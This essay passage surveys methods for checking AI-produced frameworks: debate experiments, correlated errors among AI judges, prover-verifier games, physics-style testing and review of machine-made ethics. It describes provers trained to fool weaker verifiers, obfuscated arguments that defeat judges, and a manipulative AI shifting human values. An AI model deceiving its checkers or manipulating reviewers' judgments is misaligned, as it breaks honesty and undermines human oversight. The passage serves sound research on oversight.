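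*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method for the same kinds of question. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks ten of the 66 at random, he has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of her mistakes. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, she may be wrong about just one, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, Bob wins if he can show that so few mistakes would overturn Alice's conclusion.

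The guarantee is also stronger, because it holds for each question, not just on average. But Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better without assuming more about how people make their judgments. Correct but fragile arguments are still a problem.

### Experiments with human judges

The first debate experiments, from 2022 to 2024, mostly used questions about a story that the judge could not read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. Short debates did not help in 2022, but debates did help in 2023 and 2024 when the debaters could quote from the hidden story. When nothing was hidden, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

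Two newer experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues asked people to judge statements about ten little-known developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). In both experiments, random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

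| Experiment | Accuracy before and after one adviser | Accuracy before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, little-known developments | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people who started with the right answer ended up wrong about half the time when a single adviser argued for a wrong one.

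The larger gain in the second experiment is less impressive than it looks, because those judges started below 50%, so their scores might have risen somewhat anyway, and they finished less than eight points above guessing. A separate group in the same experiment also improved, from 52.0% to 63.0%, after reading a debate. Discussing the debate with one another added no further improvement. The best result, 65.3%, came from combining judges' separate answers and giving more weight to confident ones.

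Judges can also respond to style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that devices such as jargon and extra length moved people's verdicts on detective stories by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them.

None of these experiments tested the kind of unfamiliar concept a machine might invent. The judges lacked facts, and the researchers knew the right answers. Someone who has never heard of mirror life can understand the idea from one sentence. A closer test would use judges who lack a concept that experts have. For example, people who have never studied calculus could judge debates about whether a calculation with derivatives is sound.

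People won't have time to judge every debate, so developers may want to use AI judges. The evidence that this works is mixed. In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### When machines make the same mistakes

AI systems' errors are not independent, so asking several systems for a verdict is less of a safeguard than it seems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them.

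Similar training data is a likely cause of shared errors, but it may not be the only one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) notes that some of these errors may come from flawed test questions. If the answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly will all seem to make the same mistake.

Shared errors make voting less useful. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on a test of Colombian law, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, so no vote among them could have solved those. The 17 problems were 5.2% of the total, more than twice the share expected from the correlations between pairs of models.

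Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a panel's votes are worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts n votes with an average correlation of r into an equivalent number of independent votes:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

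With this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the models' apparent errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

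A correlation of 0.39 between two panels' errors would make the second panel much less useful in a search for sound frameworks. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, 81% of the frameworks that passed two panels with independent errors were sound. With that correlation, both panels would approve about 42 sound and 43 unsound frameworks, so only about half would be sound, which is still better than the 32% from one panel alone.

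Choosing models from different families may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, inferred models' verdicts from their internal activations. On one measure, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, down from 9.8%.

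Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, they ask each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that both accept them share an error. When they used the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check could prove that at least 11% were.

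The check cannot catch models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. This limits its use for checking frameworks, because a wrong framework can be perfectly consistent.

### Checkable answers and accurate translations

Developers can also train a strong model to write solutions that a weaker one can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) did this with grade-school mathematics, in repeated rounds:

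1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, practices writing correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The prover also practices writing wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains on both kinds, and the next round begins.

As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the honest solutions but worse at judging the deceptive ones. The prover solved 60% of the problems, while a model trained only to be correct solved 80%. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax.

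*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids the loss by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a weaker model can check it. The game rewards the translator for translations that are both faithful to the original and checkable. For a school problem, part of faithfulness is easy to test, because the translation has to reach the same answer as the original.

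Translating a framework is much harder. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument that is short in a form an AI system can judge may be impossibly long in a form people can judge. Barnes and Christiano describe a similar problem with human experts, whose arguments are short because they rely on concepts the experts often trust from experience. A translator may therefore have to leave things out, and if it is trained on human approval, it will learn to leave out whatever people find confusing.

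Suppose a machine uses the corrected concept of a "tidy" number, which covers every n that divides 2ⁿ − 2, and a translator translates "tidy" as "prime". People would like this translation because it is short and familiar, but it is wrong for 341, which is tidy but not prime.

To test the translation, people could reward a critic for finding a case where the translation and the framework disagree. A good critic would find 341, and people could settle that one dispute without judging the rest of the framework. The critic would need access to the framework itself so that it could test cases of its choice.

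Another test is to change the framework without telling the translator. If the concept now covers numbers n that divide 3ⁿ − 3, it includes 6, which is not prime, because 3⁶ − 3 = 726 = 6 × 121. A translator that still calls these numbers "prime" is using a familiar word without working out what the concept covers.

People can also test a translation by giving it to a separate copy of the machine in place of the original and checking whether the copy behaves the same way. Hewitt and colleagues tested explanations of new words like this. But "lack", as a word for very short answers, passed the test even though it made no sense to people, so a translation may be accurate and still be useless to a human reader.

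People can learn a framework's claims from an accurate and clear translation, but those claims may still be wrong. The critic's help is also limited, because people may have no way to judge an objection that a translation blurs two things only the machine can tell apart.

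## How can a framework be tested where proof is not available?

Once people have an accurate translation of a mathematical framework, they can ask for proofs of its claims. They can't do this for a theory of gravity, because no proof can show that the world behaves as the theory describes. Physicists have still become very confident in general relativity. Albert Einstein completed it in 1915 after years of work, and few others could have invented it, but many people were able to test it.

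### How physicists tested general relativity

In Newton's theory, gravity is a force that acts across empty space. In Einstein's, matter curves space and time, and planets follow the straightest paths the curvature allows. Newton's theory was so accurate that any replacement had to agree with it almost everywhere. Zahavy (2026) notes in *LLMs can't jump* that Newton's theory had only one known anomaly, a tiny shift in the orbit of Mercury.

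Physicists can write both theories as a formula for the Sun's pull on a planet, per unit of the planet's mass:

Newton: GM/r²

Einstein: GM/r² × (1 + 3v²/c²)

G is the strength of gravity, M is the Sun's mass, r is the planet's distance from the Sun, v is its sideways speed and c is the speed of light. Mercury moves at about 47 kilometers per second and light at 300,000, so the extra term changes the pull by about one part in 13 million. The change is smaller for slower planets. Physicists therefore call Newton's theory a limit of Einstein's. Two centuries of evidence for Newton's theory also support Einstein's, which explains why Newton's worked so well.

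The extra term also accounts for Mercury. The planet's orbit is an ellipse, and the point closest to the Sun slowly moves around the Sun. In 1859, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that the pull of the other planets could not explain all of this movement. Later measurements put the unexplained part at about 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Einstein's theory adds 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, and Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century:

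0.1035 × 415 ≈ 43.

Astronomers had tried to save Newton's theory by proposing a planet near the Sun, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. The proposal was reasonable, since Le Verrier had predicted Neptune from a similar discrepancy in 1846. But astronomers could choose Vulcan's mass and orbit to fit the data, whereas Einstein's formula has no number to adjust.

But Einstein did know the answer in advance. A 1913 draft of his theory gave only 18 arcseconds, which was one reason he abandoned it. A prediction of something nobody has measured is better evidence, because the theory's author cannot have worked toward the result. Einstein predicted that starlight passing the edge of the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. Newton's theory gives half as much if light is treated as ordinary particles. During an eclipse in May 1919, British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun and got 1.98 arcseconds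 in Brazil and 1.61 on the island of Príncipe. Another telescope in Brazil gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian figure, but the astronomers discounted it because its images were out of focus. Much more precise measurements have since agreed with Einstein's prediction.

RAND's commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) recommends the same kind of test for discoveries by AI systems, because a system cannot retrieve a new prediction from its training data. It adds that experts will still disagree about whether a correct result is interesting.

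These tests also eliminated a good rival. In 1913, the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a theory of gravity that was simpler than Einstein's and agreed with Newton's for slow planets and weak gravity. But it implied that gravity does not bend starlight, and that Mercury's closest point to the sun moves backward by about 7 arcseconds per century. A reviewer who checked only for agreement with Newton would have had no reason to reject it.

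Other people also worked out consequences that Einstein had not foreseen. Within weeks, Karl Schwarzschild found an exact description of the space around a single round star. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was only one solution of the equations, but it revealed black holes. In 1922, Alexander Friedmann used the equations to show that the universe could be expanding. Einstein publicly accused him of a mathematical error, then admitted that Friedmann was right.

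Reviewers could test a machine-made theory by giving its written description to several groups, or to separate AI systems, and asking each to derive predictions for the same cases. If the answers differ and nobody has made a mistake, the description leaves something out. Outsiders could also find failures that the theory's maker did not look for or did not report.

Testing does not settle every choice between frameworks. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how physicists responded when an 1887 experiment failed to detect the Earth's movement through the ether. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shorten, which would cancel the expected signal. Einstein's special relativity of 1905 explained the same result without an ether. The finished versions of the two approaches predict the same measurements, so physicists chose Einstein's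 for its simplicity, much as they had chosen the real numbers over the fractions.

### Scoring machine-made laws against later papers

Nobody can test several thousand theories the way general relativity was tested, with eclipse expeditions and decades of work. Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, tried an easier method called backtesting. Their system, THEORIZER, wrote 2,856 theories about AI research from 13,744 papers. The team then checked the theories against papers published afterward.

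A user gives THEORIZER a question, such as how memory affects a language model's performance. It finds up to 100 relevant papers, extracts the results that bear on the question, and has a language model turn them into one or more laws. Each law comes with the conditions under which it should hold and the evidence for it. For comparison, Jansen and colleagues also had the language model write laws without looking up papers. In both cases they asked for accurate laws in some runs and novel ones in others.

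The system could use papers up to June 2025, and the test used papers from the following six months:

1. A second language model works out about five predictions from each law.
2. It specifies what would count as a test. If a law implies that some method improves translation, a paper must compare translations with and without the method.
3. A search program looks for recent papers that may contain such a test.
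4. The second model decides whether each paper supports the prediction, contradicts it or does neither.

| How the system wrote the laws | Average support among tested predictions | Laws with any later test | System's own estimate of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy, from memory | 88% | 45% | 79% |
| For accuracy, from papers | 90% | 51% | 83% |
| For novelty, from memory | 34% | 4% | 67% |
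| For novelty, from papers | 61% | 16% | 76% |

Reading papers made the novel laws much more reliable. The system was overconfident about its novel laws but not its cautious ones, so its confidence is least useful for the ideas people would find hardest to judge.

The 90% for cautious laws is less impressive than it looks, because a law such as "models make fewer errors when they train on more data" would pass nearly every test without teaching researchers anything. An AI judge thought that only 36 of 100 sampled cautious laws described an effect that was new relative to the papers the system had used.

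Few of the novel laws had been tested, and the 34% in the table is based on only 34 laws. A law gets tested only if somebody happens to run a relevant experiment for their own reasons, which is more likely if the law is close to what people already study. The 61% may therefore be a poor guide to the other 84% of novel laws from papers, and a law that uses a machine-only concept would probably not be tested.

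General relativity would also have done badly in a short backtest. In the six months after Einstein completed it, no astronomer tested its new predictions. In 1917, Charles St. John at Mount Wilson Observatory in California looked for one predicted effect, a slight reddening of sunlight, and did not find it. A two-year backtest could have counted this as evidence against the theory. St. John changed his mind in the 1920s, when he understood the Sun's gases better.

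Jansen and colleagues also note that researchers often don't publish negative results, which makes a wrong law harder to catch. Running new experiments would avoid this, and AI systems can already run some of them. But when an expert examined the discoveries of one such system from 2025, only 30% passed a review of the code and a repeat of the experiment.

### A system that knows only what people knew in 1911

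Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that uses a much longer stretch of history. In a February 2026 talk transcribed in IISc's *Fireside Chat*, he suggested training an AI system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity. He meant this to test whether a system has the full range of human cognitive abilities, and said that AI systems at the time of the talk could not pass.

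The system could build on work done by the end of 1911. Einstein had by then published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. He had also predicted that the Sun bends starlight, though by only 0.83 arcseconds, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. The system would still have to infer that gravity is curvature and find the right equations for it.

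Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a more general version in *The Einstein Test*. Developers would submit their system's design and training method before a committee of experts chose a historical breakthrough. This order would stop developers from building a system to rediscover one particular theory. The system would then get everything known before the breakthrough and nothing from after it.

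Keeping later knowledge out of a model's training data is difficult. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), describes a model trained on text from before 1930 that could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Old books can carry the wrong date, and a new edition may have a modern introduction. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures such leaks with questions about 2,344 historical events. Correct answers about events after the cutoff suggest that later material got into the training data.

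Another approach is to disguise the discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn well-known scientific advances into puzzles without the usual technical terms, to see whether a model can work out the solution instead of remembering it. This avoids training a new model for each cutoff date, but a capable model may recognize the disguised problem.

Early attempts at the historical test have mostly failed. Zhang reports that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and described to it how light knocks electrons out of metal. In one answer, the model said that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's explanation, but it could not develop the idea. A model limited to old text has far less to learn from than a current one, so its failure is weak evidence of what the best systems could do.

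If a system passed, this would be strong evidence that it can produce important frameworks, but much weaker evidence that people can check them. The examiners would recognize general relativity at once, because physicists have spent a century testing it. If the system produced a hundred theories of gravity, including Einstein's, physicists today could pick his out in minutes, but physicists in 1911 would have had to compare it with 99 others, some as reasonable as Nordström's.

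The test could be changed to measure checking. Physicists today already know about general relativity, so a second AI system with the same 1911 cutoff could act as the reviewer. Researchers would see whether it ranked Einstein's theory above Nordström's and which measurements it requested. They could repeat this with other true theories and with failures such as the proposed planet Vulcan, to find out which signs of a good theory were reliable before decisive evidence was available. The results would apply to AI reviewers, and human reviewers might do better or worse.

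### Good predictions without the right law

A long record of accurate predictions does not show that a machine has found the right framework. Ptolemy's astronomy is the usual example, and *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a modern one produced under controlled conditions.

Vafa and colleagues simulated planets orbiting stars under Newton's laws and trained a neural network on ten million sequences of positions. The network predicted the next position with a score above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect, including for solar systems it had not seen. Johannes Kepler had similarly described the shapes of planets' orbits before Newton explained them with a force. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had also learned that force.

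They gave it further training on a new task, which was to predict the strength of the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this simple, because the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A network that had learned the law should need only a few examples, but this one did poorly. The researchers then used a program to search for the formula that best matched its answers. For one sample of solar systems, the program found

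force ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)),

which doesn't even depend on the distance. For four other samples it found four different formulas, all of them nonsense. When the researchers did the same with a model that received the masses, speeds and relative positions directly, the program recovered Newton's law.

The network may have contained some knowledge of forces that the extra training failed to bring out. But reviewers could use the comparison between samples even on a framework whose right answer nobody knows. Even a person who doesn't know Newton's law can see that five different formulas cannot all be the universal law of gravity.

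Later work showed that the failure could be avoided. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the original network treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated labels, so it had to learn which positions were close together. They used ordinary numbers instead and added some noise during training to keep small errors from growing. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a whole curve and began to represent forces, as Newton had.

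Liu and colleagues describe these changes as simple and general, but they knew which law they hoped to find. Researchers studying unknown physics would not know whether to restrict a network in this way, or which of two successful networks had the better framework.

One way to choose between frameworks is to apply them to a changed situation. Suppose a spacecraft fires its engine halfway around an orbit. The old ellipse now gives the wrong path, but someone who knows the forces can add the engine's push and calculate the new one. Newton's theory also covers tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses do not. According to Zhang, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the orbit study, told reporters that scientists should judge AI systems by the simplicity and scope of their theories as well as by accuracy.

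A theory is also easier to check if people can test its parts separately. General relativity assumes that a body's weight is exactly proportional to its resistance to being pushed. Zahavy notes that experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion. A network that only turns inputs into outputs has no such assumption to examine. Shalyt and colleagues argue that when such a network makes a mistake, its developers can retrain it but cannot say which idea was wrong.

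### Subjects with little or no feedback

Frameworks in ethics often make no measurable predictions. A framework for long-range strategy may make many. It might predict that a certain treaty will prevent a war over the next two centuries, but the result would come too late to help anyone decide whether to sign. Bowkis and colleagues use the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One of their examples is measuring whether an advanced AI system is safe. Researchers can't responsibly test this by putting the system in charge of something dangerous, so they measure substitutes, such as its honesty in an interview, and then have to judge how much the results reveal about its safety.

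In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith argues for using AI systems first on alignment research that experiments or formal methods can test. The results could then help people automate conceptual alignment research, which is harder to evaluate. For example, researchers might learn from experiments how to tell when a model is arguing for a view that it has reason to believe is false, and apply that when the same model writes about ethics. This would work only if the methods carry over from questions with known answers to questions without them, and that is hard to check too.

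In *Building AIs that do human like philosophy*, Carlsmith expects that sufficiently advanced systems will be able to reason about philosophy as people do, and is more concerned about whether they will. He thinks this might be harder to ensure than good conceptual research in general, because ethics may be especially difficult to evaluate. The right answers in ethics may also depend on what people are like, rather than being objective. If so, a very intelligent machine could reason without error and still reach an ethics that is wrong for people.

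Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about these problems, is more pessimistic. Mathematicians know what counts as a proof, but philosophers have no comparable account of what makes their reasoning reliable. Dai has compared philosophy to a debate that can go on forever, because somebody may always find a new counterargument. A machine could learn to write convincing philosophy from human examples, but people would have no agreed standard for judging whether it was right. He has called for more work on metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy works and makes progress.

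People can recognize some bad philosophy even without a standard. Philosophers regularly persuade one another that an argument has a gap, and students get better at finding such gaps with practice. People therefore have several partial tests, each of which can detect some kinds of mistake.

### Consistency and settled cases

The easiest thing to check is whether a framework contradicts itself. Suppose a machine proposes an ethics with two principles:

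- Adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, never makes the world worse.
- If two worlds have the same number of people, the one with more well-being in total, shared more equally, is better.

Suppose ten people each have a well-being of 100. By the first principle, adding 990 people with a well-being of 1 each is no worse, and it makes the total 1,990. If all 1,000 people had a well-being of 2 instead, the total would be 2,000, shared equally, which is better by the second principle. Together, the principles imply that a thousand lives barely worth living are better than ten excellent ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who developed such arguments in the 1980s, called this kind of conclusion repugnant.

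Anyone can follow this arithmetic, including people who could not have invented the framework. It shows that they must give up one of the principles, the judgment that the ten excellent lives are better, or the assumption that "better than" carries over from one step to the next. It does not show which to give up.

A framework can also be consistent because it has no content. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from physics. For a complicated system, scientists often want a simplified description that can predict its own future. One description represents every state of the system as zero, so its prediction that the next state will also be zero is always right. On a collection of 129 chaotic systems, this description passed a standard test 124 times. It failed every time when the researchers also required a description to preserve certain measurable quantities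 chosen in advance.

In ethics, the view that everything is permitted never contradicts itself, so checking for consistency cannot rule it out. Reviewers can rule it out by requiring a framework to give the right answers in settled cases. For example, it must imply that slavery and torture for fun are wrong. Similarly, general relativity has to agree with Newton's theory where Newton's theory works.

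But people have sometimes been wrong about what was settled. Around 1785, in an essay he never published, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham used his principle of maximizing happiness to argue that the law should not punish sex between men. Most of his contemporaries would have taken this conclusion as proof that his principle was flawed, but many people today count it in the principle's favor.

Reviewers should therefore not reject a framework for a single disagreement, but they can ask for an explanation of it. Einstein's theory implies how far Newton's is off and why nobody had noticed. An ethical framework that contradicts a common judgment should likewise come with an explanation of why people found the judgment convincing, such as self-interest or a false belief about the facts. This test is weaker than in physics because a clever system could invent such an explanation for any judgment.

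A machine trained on most human writing could also fit its framework to the settled cases, because its training data already contains them. To avoid this, researchers could try an ethical version of the 1911 test by training a system on texts from before 1700 and seeing whether it comes to oppose slavery. If it did, that would suggest its reasoning can correct the errors of that period, at least where people now agree on what they were.

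### Independent rediscovery and reversible trials

A framework is less likely to be the result of one person's mistake if several thinkers reach it separately. Bentham helped found utilitarianism, the view that people should promote everyone's well-being. More than two thousand years earlier, the followers of the Chinese philosopher Mozi also judged actions by whether they benefited everyone, and Bentham almost certainly knew nothing about them.

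Agreement is still only moderate evidence. People in many ancient cultures separately concluded that the Earth is flat, because it looks flat wherever people live. Machines trained on the same texts would have even more in common than those cultures did, and they often make the same errors. A better test would be to train systems on separate philosophical traditions, or on different kinds of data, and keep them from seeing one another's work. Reviewers would then have to decide whether the resulting frameworks agree or merely use similar words.

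People can also try out a framework before they are sure of it, if they can undo the results. Suppose a machine produces a new theory of how a charity should compare helping people now with helping people in the future. The charity could use the theory for 2% of its budget for three years and keep its existing approach for the rest. It would learn whether the theory's recommendations are usable and whether staff can predict them. It might also find that the theory leads to a project that everyone involved considers absurd.

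The trial would not show whether the theory is right about people who will live in 300 years. It would also be harder to reverse than it seems if the charity hired people who believed in the theory and lost people who didn't. A trial makes the most sense when the action is also acceptable under several competing frameworks. The case for one is much weaker when the action permanently removes other choices, such as giving a machine control that people cannot take back, even if the framework has passed every earlier test.

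Reviewers of a long-range strategy can ask for predictions about the near future. A plan to prevent wars over two centuries probably implies something about what governments will do next year. A wrong prediction would count against the plan, but a right one would only weakly support it, because a theory can work for a year and fail over a century.

### When the framework changes the judge

All of these tests rely on people's judgment, and a framework may change that judgment. In a common method in ethics, which the philosopher John Rawls named "reflective equilibrium" in 1971, people compare their principles with their judgments about particular cases and revise either one until they fit together. If a machine supplies the principles along with excellent arguments for them, people may revise only their judgments.

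Suppose reviewers disagree with a new framework on 6 of 20 cases. They spend a month discussing the framework with the machine that produced it, and then disagree on only one. The final score doesn't show whether they learned something or got used to the framework's way of describing the cases.

Dai warned in 2018 that AI systems could corrupt human values without anyone intending it. People formed their values in familiar circumstances, and these values may give bad results when people face new choices or arguments, much as a neural network can fail on inputs unlike its training data. A manipulative AI system could exploit the same weakness on purpose.

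One reply is that judgments have to be able to change. People who opposed slavery in the eighteenth century changed many other people's minds, and a rule that protected existing judgments would have blocked that change. Physicists also had to give up the intuition that two events either happen at the same time or do not. But physicists could check the new view against measurements, which reviewers of an ethical framework usually can't do. The worry is more serious if Carlsmith is right that ethics may depend on what people are like, because a machine that changes what people value may then also change which answers are right for them.

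As a precaution, reviewers can write down their judgments about a range of cases before they see the framework, and keep a second group away from it for comparison. They can also wait several months and hear the best objections before giving a final verdict.

Researchers would learn even more by testing the reviewing process with a framework that people already know is bad, as *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* did with the empty description. They would put a serious flaw into an ethical framework, ask the same machine to argue for it equally well, and present it to a third group. If that group's judgments shifted just as far, the first group's change of mind would be poor evidence for the new framework. If they shifted much less, the new framework would have passed a real test. People would still have to use their present judgment to decide whether the reviewers' earlier or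 later judgments were better.
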